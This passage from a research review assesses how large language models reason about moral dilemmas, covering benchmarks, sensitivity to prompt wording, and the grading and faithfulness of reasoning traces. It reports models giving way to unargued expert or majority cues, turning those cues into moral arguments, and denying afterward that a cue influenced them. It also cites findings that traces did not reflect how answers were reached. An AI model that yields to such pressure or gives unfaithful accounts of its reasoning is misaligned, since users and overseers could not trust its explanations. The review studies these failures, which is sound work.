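Takemoto (2026) comes closer to the question in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. He tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. For each of nine factors, such as age or the number of people, he measured how much it changed a model's choices and compared the result with the human average. Larger models were closer to that average, though a tenfold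 increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. Reasoning models were closer than other models of the same size, mainly among small models. Distance from the average also varied less among large models. Takemoto suggests that large models may be converging on one moral profile that reflects their training data, or that they may just be more consistent, without sharing any values. His data do not show which explanation is right. The worldwide average is also an odd benchmark, because a model can be close to it without matching any country's preferences.

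The argument that pluralism has been lost also has weaknesses. Five models aren't a sample of the public, so a three-to-two split among them need not match any division among people. Some splits look accidental, such as those on the two dilemmas where the models disagreed under only one wording, and these aren't worth preserving. A model can agree with the others and still present the opposing view well, so verdicts alone can't establish that the view is missing. Thinking can't be the main cause of the uniformity in Madur's data, because the five models already agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios with thinking off, including nine of the ten policy dilemmas. Turning it off would therefore do very little to make verdicts more diverse.

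## Whether verdicts hold when irrelevant details change

Researchers can measure how much the reasoning phase changes a verdict by asking the same question with thinking on and off. They can also keep the reasoning phase fixed and change the question in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict. This tests one part of care, the ability to ignore irrelevant considerations. A verdict is stable if it stays the same when researchers reverse the order of the options, ask for a different answer format or apply pressure that supplies no moral reason, such as by calling an inheritance tax a "death tax".

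Suppose a model decides that a hospital should treat the younger of two patients. If it chooses the older patient once the question lists him first, its verdict is unstable. If it still chooses the younger patient after the user adds that this patient has refused the treatment, the model is rigid, because the refusal is a new moral reason. A model that always chooses the younger patient passes every stability test, so these tests can't distinguish a rigid model from a careful one. A full test would also include changes that should affect the verdict, but most studies include only irrelevant ones.

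### The same quarrel, told and asked differently

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A verdict can blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite every post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the narration, for example from "I" to "the main person". Six inserted a line meant to sway the reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged the core conflict unchanged in all of them.

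Four direct-answer models judged every version. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, lines meant to sway the verdict flipped 10.8%, and changes of narration flipped 24.3%. The models' verdicts also varied on 8.3% of posts across three runs of the unedited text, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise. That baseline is slightly too high for the comparison, because it counts a post if any of the three runs differed, while a flip compares one run with the majority. The effect of narration is too large to be noise, but part of it may come from the prompts for those versions, which also replaced the forum's labels with plainer ones, such as "main person at fault".

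Some of the swaying lines contain relevant information. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's conduct, so a model that blames the narrator more after reading it may be responding to a reason. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds no such evidence, but lines like it raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, the narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine often gives her severe anxiety. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the post's closing question, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

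Rearranging the prompt around an unedited post also changed verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of them, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt (a separate message that sets the model's task) changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that prompt layout matters more than anything in the text. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because they tested layout on 100 posts chosen so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. Verdicts that blame both sides or neither flip several times as often as verdicts that blame the other party, and they make up a much larger share of this sample than of the forum. Asking a direct-answer model to explain first is also a relevant change, because it is a form of chain-of-thought prompting. A flip may only mean that writing out reasons changed the answer.

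A model that already reasons before it answers should depend less on the layout. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four reasoning models 100 original posts and 100 examples of each kind of rewrite, 1,200 texts in all. Each model judged every text in three layouts: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt. The table shows how often all three verdicts matched.

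| Direct-answer model → reasoning model | Same verdict in all three layouts |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same, thinking on | 67.8% → 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 58.6% → 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B → QwQ-32B | 59.6% → 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 → o3-mini | 58.9% → 78.4% |

Only the Claude row compares the same model with and without reasoning, though the two DeepSeek models share a base model. With about 1,100 usable texts per model, the sampling error on a difference is around two percentage points, so neither the Claude gain nor the DeepSeek gain is clearly above zero. The OpenAI gain is much larger, but o3-mini and GPT-4.1 differ in far more than their reasoning. The two Qwen models also differ in size. In the models tested, reasoning did little to make verdicts less dependent on how the researchers asked for them. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be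 more consistent.

### Whether checking unsettles a verdict

Three of the four reasoning models show their traces. A judge model checked 9,831 of these for verification, defined as testing the conclusion against the facts, reconsidering the first leaning or seriously considering another reading of the case. It found verification in 45.8%. A model's verdicts matched across all three layouts in 37.9% of the cases where it verified every time, compared with 76.2% of those where it never verified.

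Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favour the explanation that hard cases cause both verification and instability, over the alternative that verification itself makes verdicts less stable. They point out that verification clusters by post. When one model verified on a post, the other models did so 85.2% of the time. Evidence from the direct-answer models also suggests that hard cases cause the instability, since those models flipped most on posts where their answers to the unedited text had varied, even though they had no reasoning trace that could have caused the flips. Turning thinking on also didn't make Claude less stable overall, as it should have if verification did much damage.

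However, an appendix to the same paper gives the share of traces with verification as 85.6%, nearly twice the figure in the main text. At that rate, an 85.2% chance that another model also verifies would not show clustering, because it is about the same as the overall rate.

In the appendix, half of Claude's traces are rated as strong verification, meaning the rethinking could plausibly have changed the verdict, compared with only 14.0% of QwQ-32B's. QwQ's traces often cycle through the options with a "but wait" at each turn. It is unclear whether shallow checking goes with unstable verdicts, because QwQ had the highest flip rate of the three models but ranks ahead of DeepSeek R1 in the table above. A better test would be to run one model many times on the same post and compare the runs with and without verification. Until somebody does this, it is safer to treat verification as mostly a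 sign that a case is hard.

### Appeals to experts and majorities

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, applied pressure more directly. Nine models, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two options each. A note before the question said that experts, or most respondents, favoured one option, without giving an argument for it. Half of the notes favoured the answer the benchmark counts as right, and half favoured the other.

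Two rates describe what the models did. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of right answers that a model abandons after a misleading nudge. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after a helpful one. Their ratio measures how selective the model is:

$$A = \frac{\text{BCR}}{\text{HCR}}$$

$A$ is 1 for a model that follows good and bad nudges equally often, and well above 1 for a model that follows good nudges and resists bad ones. The table gives averages over the nine models for the strongest nudges, and its last column is the average of the models' individual ratios. On factual questions that average is 1.58, well above the ratio of the two average rates (1.26), because a few models followed good nudges much more often than bad ones (GPT-4o's ratio was 3.26).

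| Questions and prompt | HCR | BCR | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, direct answer | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral, direct answer | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |
| Moral, chain-of-thought prompt | 50.7% | 51.0% | 1.01 |

Chain-of-thought prompting made the models more compliant in both directions, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore "irrelevant social noise". It did the same on factual questions, where HCR rose to 47.4% and $A$ fell to 1.18. The prompt limited reasoning to one or two sentences. Kim and Flanigan removed this limit only for GPT-4o, which then did worse. On moral questions with an appeal to experts, it abandoned about 10% of its right answers when it answered directly, 32% with brief reasoning and 56% with unlimited reasoning.

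The increase may be partly an artefact. Kim and Flanigan report one baseline for each model, apparently from the direct prompt. If so, any answer that changed because of the instruction to reason, rather than the nudge, also counts as compliance. The experiment also tested prompted reasoning steps, mostly in models not trained for long reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning models.

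A deeper problem with the contrast between factual and moral questions is how it defines "right" and "wrong" answers. The moral labels come from ETHICS, a benchmark that covers commonsense morality, duties, justice and virtue. Kim and Flanigan use these labels as a reference point without claiming they are moral truth. But before any nudge, each of the nine models matched the labels between 47.9% and 53.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. To exclude ambiguous items, they repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but their counts imply that the models' answers still matched the labels only about 51% of the time.

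If the benchmark's labels are unrelated to the models' answers, $A$ will be close to 1 however the models handle pressure. In both rates, the nudge opposes the model's first answer, and the only difference is whether the label matches that answer. When the labels match no more often than chance, the "right" and "wrong" answers are two random halves of the same set, so a model will give way about equally often in each. Agreement could be at chance because the questions are contested, because the models are bad at them, or because something went wrong in the conversion to two options. The last is worth checking, since even GPT-4o scored 48.6%. Whatever the cause, an $A$ of 1 would be poor evidence that models treat moral pressure differently from factual pressure.

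The models dropped about 37% of their moral answers because a note claimed, without an argument, that other people disagreed. Measuring this doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so it is the part of the result that still applies to contested questions, where there is no right answer. Some movement might be reasonable, because a person who learned that nearly everybody disagreed could sensibly reconsider. But these notes favored each option equally often, so following them could not have improved a model's answers overall.

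Kim and Flanigan also classified 500 reasoning traces from cases where a model had followed a misleading nudge. In 81.6% of the moral traces, the reasoning itself incorporated the nudge. In one example, the nudge was a claim that most respondents approved of staying up late to help a boss. The model wrote that this is "commonly accepted in professional settings" and concluded that it is morally acceptable. In another 16.0% of the moral traces, the reasoning reached the benchmark's answer but the final line contradicted it, compared with 34.8% of the factual traces. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a nudge fails to sway the reasoning. The classification assumes that the benchmark's answer is right. Still, a user who read the trace about the boss would see an argument for the verdict and might not notice that the nudge had prompted it.

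### Pushing in both directions

Testing a cue in only one direction can make a model seem to comply with the cue when something else is happening. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each choice without a cue, with a cue for one option and with the matching cue for the other. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on had to save either five young people or six old people. By default, it saved the old. It saved the young in five of eight runs when the cue favoured them, and in six of eight when the cue favoured the old. The second cue had backfired, which a test of the first cue alone would not have shown.

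Blandfort and colleagues measure a cue's effect by the change in the odds of choosing an option. If $r_0(d)$ is the odds of choosing option $d$ without a cue and $r_d(d)$ is the odds with a cue in its favour, then

$$s(d) = \log r_d(d) - \log r_0(d)$$

A positive $s$ means the cue worked, and a negative $s$ means it backfired. If a model saves the young 60% of the time without a cue and 80% with one, $s$ is log 4 − log 1.5, or about 0.98. The researchers can then compare $s$ for the two options. In about 40% of the conditions where a model had shown no preference between two groups of people, the matching cues had significantly different effects. A benchmark without cues would have rated the model as impartial in all of those conditions.

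The researchers tested how seven types of cue affected the choices of five model families in three settings. The cues included a user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result and three earlier examples with answers. In the triage task, the model chooses which of two groups to save. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, contains questions such as who was forgetful, when the text gives no evidence either way. The researchers removed its "unknown" option, so the model had to pick somebody. DailyDilemmas contains everyday choices, and its cues favoured a value such as courage or loyalty. On average, a cue changed the choice rate by 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating a run without a cue changed the rate by at most 2.5 points.

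The next table shows the average absolute value of $s$ with reasoning off and on. Higher values mean the model was easier to move in either direction.

| Model | Triage, off → on | BBQ, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.42 → 1.46 | 1.00 → 1.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.48 → 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.22 → 0.85 | not reported |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.56 → 1.11 | 0.86 → 1.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.88 → 0.57 | 0.89 → 0.71 |

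Reasoning made four of the five models steadier on triage, but it made three of the four models tested on BBQ easier to sway. On DailyDilemmas, it did not clearly reduce the effect of the cues. The rows test reasoning in different ways. Llama has no thinking mode, so its "on" condition is a step-by-step prompt, and the Qwen row compares two separately released versions. Of the three models whose thinking can be turned on and off, only Grok became much steadier on triage.

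The averages also hide opposite changes for different cues. On triage, reasoning cut the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and assigned roles by an average of 65%, and on BBQ by between 5% and 26%. But it more than tripled the effect of the worked examples in both settings. The traces suggest this happened because models tended to discount social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were meant to follow. Reading the examples this way isn't clearly a mistake, because people who show three solved cases usually want the pattern continued. In the triage task, however, each example saved the favoured group even though it had fewer people, which a careful judge might have questioned.

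The two settings may differ because triage gives a reasoning model a relevant basis for choosing, which is the size of each group. Models saved the larger group in 97% of triage conditions with reasoning on and 82% with it off. BBQ's questions have no such feature, so a model that searches them for a reason will find little except the cue. This explanation is a guess, and a version of triage with equal groups throughout would test it.

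Models' own accounts are little help in detecting the problem. Blandfort and colleagues followed up by asking whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence the choice. In 78% of cases after significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had mattered. Most of these denials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek rarely backfired on triage, and when it did, it usually said that the cue had pushed it the other way.

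### Steadier about people, easier to persuade

These results seem to conflict with Madur's finding that thinking slightly reduced how often verdicts varied with the people in a scenario, while consistency across paraphrases hardly changed. Those small gains could be chance, but they could also be real without contradicting the other results, because the studies changed different things. Madur changed who the people in the dilemma were, and nothing in the prompt recommended an answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the narration and the layout of the request. Kim and Flanigan, like Blandfort and colleagues, added text that favoured one option.

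Reasoning could make verdicts more stable when the people in a case change, but less stable when advice is added. A model that reasons looks for considerations that bear on the verdict. It can set aside a person's job or age, which is often irrelevant, but it may build its argument on an expert's opinion, a survey or a set of worked examples, because these look relevant.

Reasoning can also improve a model's behaviour under pressure without making it more resistant to pressure. In *Principled Under Pressure*, moral deliberation cut the choices that violated a model's own judgment by about 70% in Llama-3.1 and by just over a quarter in OLMo-3, compared with a non-moral task. The reductions were almost the same when the researchers removed the pressure, so most of the benefit seems to come from better choices in general.

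Training can make a model's verdicts more stable when the options are reordered without making them more resistant to the user's framing. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to argue about moral questions, with its own scores as the reward. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts before this training and 6.6% after it. On a separate set of posts from people seeking advice, the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. It sided with whichever party told the story in 44.0% of cases after training, about as often as before (45.3%). Giving the untrained model demonstrations in the prompt cut the flips from reversed options to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

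## What reasoning traces consider, and whether the answer follows from them

A model can reach the same verdict under every wording of a question and still give poor reasons for it. Researchers can assess the quality of those reasons by grading the model's reasoning trace, but a good grade doesn't show that the reasons produced the answer. Testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

### Grading a trace against expert criteria

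*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed grading scheme. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some from people seeking advice and some in which an AI system must act by itself. For each dilemma, one expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for a good analysis and another revised them. In all, 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, positive for something a good analysis includes and negative for a fault. Each also belongs to one of five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, clear process, logical process, helpful outcome and harmless outcome.

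An automated judge, the open model GPT-oss-120b, reads the trace and answers yes or no for each criterion. In a check on 100 dilemmas, its lowest F1 score in any category was 0.76 against an expert's labels. A second expert's lowest was 0.73, so the judge is about as reliable as another human grader. The score for a dilemma is

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, m_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

Here $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the trace satisfies it and 0 if not. A trace satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. (The formula printed in the paper differs from this, but the paper's verbal description and its reported scores both fit the version above.)

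One of the dilemmas concerns a climbing team near a Himalayan summit. If the team turns back, it loses the season's only chance to collect medical data, and years of grant funding are at risk. But Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's close friend, says she can monitor the symptoms and wants to go on. The experts' list has 18 positive criteria worth 45 points and two negative ones worth 6. An imagined trace that recommends turning back might score as follows:

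| What the trace does | Points |
|---|---|
| Sets out the conflict between research and safety, with the issues and implications on each side | 13 of 13 |
| Notes that Alex is the strongest climber, that others may therefore be in danger too, and that a sicker Alex would burden the team | 7 of 7 |
| Reaches a clear decision, justifies it and ties it to the stated values | 8 of 8 |
| Leaves out the possible medical treatments, the grant, the reputations at stake, the risk to the project and Maya's wishes | 0 of 17 |
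| Avoids calling one option universally correct, and avoids leaving Alex behind with Maya | 6 of 6 |
| **Total** | **34 of 51, or 67%** |

The example also shows some weaknesses of the method. Three criteria worth nine points reward almost the same thing, naming the conflict between the research and a colleague's safety, although the instructions told experts to avoid overlap. Another five points depend on acknowledging Maya's wishes, which a sensible leader might consider but give little weight. An empty trace would score 12%, because it commits neither fault.

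The criteria do not seem to favour one verdict over the other. For 30 of the dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality arguments of about 500 words for each of the two options. The two sets averaged 53 and 55, which is not a significant difference. These scores also help interpret the models' results, since even a trained philosopher who writes a page on a dilemma satisfies only about half of the weighted criteria.

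### What the traces leave out

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas and graded the traces and the final answers separately. The table shows the average share of criteria satisfied.

| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Satisfied by traces | Satisfied by final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear process | 13% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
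| Logical process | 24% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 16% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 8% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Traces score lowest on logical process, which covers how the considerations relate to each other and why one outweighs another. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for this dimension, but its figures for individual models average 47.9%.) In one dilemma, an AI chess tutor must decide whether to give students fewer hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace lists the students, parents and coaches, but never connects heavy reliance on hints with worse play in the coming tournament. The high score for harmlessness doesn't necessarily show good reasoning. In the climbing example, both harmlessness criteria are faults to avoid, so a trace that discusses very little can satisfy them.

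For every model, the final answer scored higher than the trace. The gap was largest for the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces scored 36.1 and its answers 74.3, slightly above GPT-5's answers at 73.2. Chiu and colleagues point out that providers of closed models tend to release a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. A summary can drop points needed to meet the criteria, so Gemini's low trace scores don't show that it barely thinks about a dilemma before answering. Differences in trace scores between models also partly reflect how providers summarise the traces.

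The largest model's traces did not score highest in any of the five model families. GPT-oss-20b scored 57.7 and GPT-oss-120b scored 50.8, but the smaller model's traces were almost twice as long (2,338 characters compared with 1,272). Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while smaller ones have to write it out. If so, the score measures how much a model writes as well as how carefully it reasons.

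The length correction multiplies a model's score by $1000/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the average length of its traces in characters. After this correction, the largest model leads in four of the five families. But the correction is too strong, because a model whose traces are four times as long needs four times the original score to get the same corrected score. GPT-5's traces average 3,895 characters, so even a perfect set could score only 26 after correction. Claude Opus 4.1 has a corrected score of 40.0 and GPT-5 has 15.7, mainly because Claude's traces are shorter.

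Across the 14 models, trace scores correlate only weakly with answer scores (r = 0.21, p = 0.47 on the regular scores). With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive. Correcting for length raises the measured correlation to 0.47 (p = 0.08), but mostly because of two Claude models with short traces and short answers. Without them, the corrected correlation falls to about 0.1. These correlations compare model averages, so they can't show whether a better trace leads to a better answer within one model.

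Results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference didn't predict the trace scores either, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.22. This gives no support to the idea that RLVR's gains on checkable problems carry over to moral analysis, though 14 models are too few to rule it out. *MoReBench* also has no direct-answer models for comparison, so it can't show whether a reasoning phase makes answers more careful.

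A smaller set of 150 dilemmas tests steerability, meaning how well models reason from a moral theory they are told to use. Traces scored highest on Kantian ethics (65.9) and utilitarianism (64.8), and lowest on contractarianism (56.7), the view that moral rules are those self-interested bargainers would agree to. Two models that score alike on ordinary dilemmas may therefore differ when a user asks for a less familiar point of view.

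### Giving models the philosophers' task

A model may score low because it can't identify the considerations that matter in a dilemma, or because it can but left them out. To distinguish these explanations, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gave models the same task as the experts. Each model read a dilemma and wrote its own grading criteria, and the same judge checked how much of the experts' list the model's criteria covered.

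| Model | Human criteria covered by the model's list | Score of the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Every model covered far more of the human criteria when asked for a list than when asked for an answer. In an ordinary answer, a model has to select points and make an argument, so it will omit points it could have named. Zhu and Lazar conclude that *MoReBench* underestimates what models know about moral problems.

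The small models' results make this conclusion less certain. Llama 3.1 8B is an old direct-answer model, yet its lists covered more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Even small models may be able to identify most of what matters in a dilemma. But the check may also be too lenient, since the judge looks only for the same underlying moral point, and a general item such as "considers everyone affected" could match many specific ones. Grading a list written for a different dilemma would show how much coverage comes from generic items alone.

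Models also raised points that the experts had left out. On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 items that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts' list, summed over 11 models. But 2,559 of the models' extra items are advice that applies to any dilemma. They concern practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or linking the reasoning to the conclusion. For consequences, harms and benefits, the counts are nearly equal, at 878 for the models and 917 for the experts.

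The critique also addresses the wording of the human criteria. The instructions asked for points that most good answers would make, whichever line of argument they follow. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria it judged not to meet this requirement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The revisions changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models' answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

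Some increase was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to satisfy. The rewriting also narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 11.7 points to 7.6. The very small Gemma 3 4B scored within a point of GPT-5.4 both before the rewriting (69.7 and 70.2) and after it (89.0 and 89.9). Either the two models analyse dilemmas about equally well, or neither version of the criteria reliably separates a careful answer from a generic one. More general wording could make that separation harder still. In the climbing case, the most informative criterion is a specific one, whether the answer recognises that illness in the strongest climber may signal danger for the rest. A model that makes this point has clearly considered the details of the climb, but a rewritten criterion that accepted any mention of "risks to the team" would not show whether it had.

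A score of 60 or 70 on *MoReBench* is therefore poor evidence that a model reasons badly about morality. Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether such a score is above or below human level. The expert arguments in *MoReBench* allow a rough comparison. They scored 53 and 55, while the models' answers averaged 72.3. This doesn't show that models reason better than philosophers, because the models' answers were perhaps 50% longer and the experts covered only 30 dilemmas. But it would be hard to argue from these scores that models reason worse.

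However, a model that can list considerations doesn't necessarily use them. Someone who asks whether to leave a teaching job sees the answer, but not the list the model could have written. Zhu and Lazar accept that criteria of this kind can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it.

### Whether the trace produces the answer

A trace is faithful if it reports the considerations that led to the answer. Faithfulness is separate from quality, because an excellent trace could still omit those considerations.

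Chiu and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their reasoning traces. They used the 30 dilemmas for which experts had argued both sides, and recorded what each of three models chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced each trace with an expert's argument and had the model answer again. The models changed their choice in 80.7 to 92.3% of cases when the argument supported the other option, but in only 1.3 to 9.3% when it supported the option they had already chosen (the paper's table gives 9.6% for the top figure, and the text and table disagree about which model was the third). The low rate with agreeing arguments shows that the switch to an expert's prose did not cause the changes.

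The experiment shows that a trace can influence the answer. Chiu and colleagues also conclude that traces are likely faithful in this setting, but that doesn't follow. Suppose a model favors treating the younger of two patients only because the question lists that patient first. It then writes a trace about life expectancy and gives the answer that the trace supports. If a researcher replaced this trace with an argument for the older patient, the answer would probably flip, and the model would pass the test. But its original trace would have left out the order of the patients, which determined its answer.

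To catch this, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and see whether the trace mentions it when the answer changes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work of this kind found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote traces that did not reflect how they reached their answers. Kim and Flanigan's models wrote traces that turned a bare claim about majority opinion into a moral argument, which suggests the same problem.

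The result also doesn't show which part of the inserted text changed the models' choices. The experts were instructed to reach a distinct conclusion, so the models may have copied the recommendation and ignored the argument. A useful check would be to insert the deliberately poor arguments that experts had written for the same dilemmas. If these changed as many choices as the good arguments did, the models would be following the conclusion rather than the reasons.

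In Madur's comparison, turning thinking on changed far fewer verdicts, at most 9%. The two results are compatible if a model's own trace usually supports the verdict it would have given anyway. An opposing trace can then overturn the verdict, even though the model rarely writes one itself. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies used different models and dilemmas, but it suggests that the effect of replacing a trace is a poor measure of how much a model's own thinking contributes to its verdict.

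### The same principles for every dilemma

Some researchers doubt that polished moral reasons are a sign of careful thought. Kasat and colleagues examined the style of models' justifications using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, from social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and from abstract principles such as rights and human dignity at stages 5 and 6.

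Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's case of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his wife. The researchers asked each question in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. A judge model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 replies.

| Stage | Models' replies | People (approximate) |
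|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models' average stages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and the averages for the six dilemmas ranged from 5.28 to 5.61. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average from 5.20 to 5.48, but the differences between prompts were not significant. Reasoning models also had no consistent style of their own. Qwen3-235B with thinking had the highest average, at 6.00, but DeepSeek R1 (5.33) was below DeepSeek V3.1 (5.50).

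Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that alignment training teaches models the language of mature moral judgment without the thinking behind it. They also report that some models gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for actions typical of stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, the two large reasoning models. This is slight evidence that reasoning brings models' choices closer to their stated reasons.

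The scale is a weak basis for these conclusions. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that developmental psychologists dispute it, and that its top stages closely resemble what RLHF rewards. Models trained to talk about rights and dignity will reach those stages whether or not they reason well. The judges had the same kind of training, and no human checked their labels. The comparison with people is also doubtful, because the paper names the Moral Machine experiment as a source for its human baseline, and that experiment recorded people's choices but not their reasons.

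A deeper problem with the claimed mismatch between reasons and actions is that the stages describe kinds of reasons, not kinds of actions. Heinz could steal the drug because he would miss his wife or because life matters more than property, so the theft belongs to no stage. Replies at the same stage can also differ in their reasoning. One might defend keeping a promise and another drawing lots in a lifeboat, and both could count as stage 5 on quite different grounds.

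A narrower finding holds despite these objections. Models of every size tested appeal to high principles on almost every dilemma, so such principles in a trace are weak evidence of how carefully the model considered the case.

### Whether readers notice a bad explanation

Traces and explanations also affect the people who read them, and a reader who checked the reasoning could catch some of a model's mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this. Each of 800 participants saw one everyday scenario with an image, a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, and a step-by-step explanation written by GPT-4V. The researchers left some explanations intact and put one kind of error into each of the others: an omission of a necessary step, a contradiction, or a hallucinated detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated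 their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers seem to be worst at spotting omissions, which about three in five missed even though they had just been told to look for an error. Park, Deng and colleagues note that some may have considered the missing step too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common fault GPT-5.2 found in unedited explanations from six models, appearing in 56 to 68% of cases. The *MoReBench* results suggest a similar weakness in reasoning traces, which satisfied only about half of the criteria for identifying considerations.

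Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who saw an intact explanation, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who noticed an error gave an average of 1.99. The direction of causation is unclear, because people who already disagree with a verdict may search harder for mistakes, or finding a mistake may turn them against the verdict.

Confident wording reduced the share of readers who reported an error to 40.5%, compared with 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust were about the same with either wording. These averages appear to include the intact explanations, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct detections.

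These explanations were short, and researchers had edited them. A full trace can run to several pages and change direction many times, which probably makes a missing consideration even harder to notice, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Advice that shares a person's reasons but not the decision

People may also judge advice by whether they like its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with the reasons from agreement with the decision. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the person's values favoured and defended it with those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's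 values but recommended the opposite option.

If someone puts family first and is considering a promotion, this last adviser might recommend taking it because the money will support the children. When asked whom they would consult, participants chose this kind of adviser most often, in 40% of selections. That was 10.1 percentage points more than the adviser that matched only the decision and 8.3 points more than the one that matched both.

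The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks. The adviser that matched both gained 12.9 points relative to the one that matched only their reasons, and no adviser was consistently the favourite. The share of people who wanted no adviser at all also rose as the tasks gave the adviser more control, from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting it act on their behalf.

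One explanation is that people seeking advice want someone who shares their concerns to challenge their first inclination, but want more predictability from an agent that acts for them. A simpler explanation is also possible, because Park, Varadarajan and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it. Some people who put family first may have wanted the promotion all along, in which case the adviser that was meant to oppose them actually agreed with them. Asking participants for a decision before showing them the replies would show whether this happened.

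Under either explanation, preferring familiar reasons does little to protect people from bad advice. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write four replies to each dilemma, one for each combination of the two options and two values, and annotators could usually identify both the option and the value. A model that can use a person's values to defend either option can win that person's approval without having weighed the case.

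## Political position, even-handedness and coverage of views

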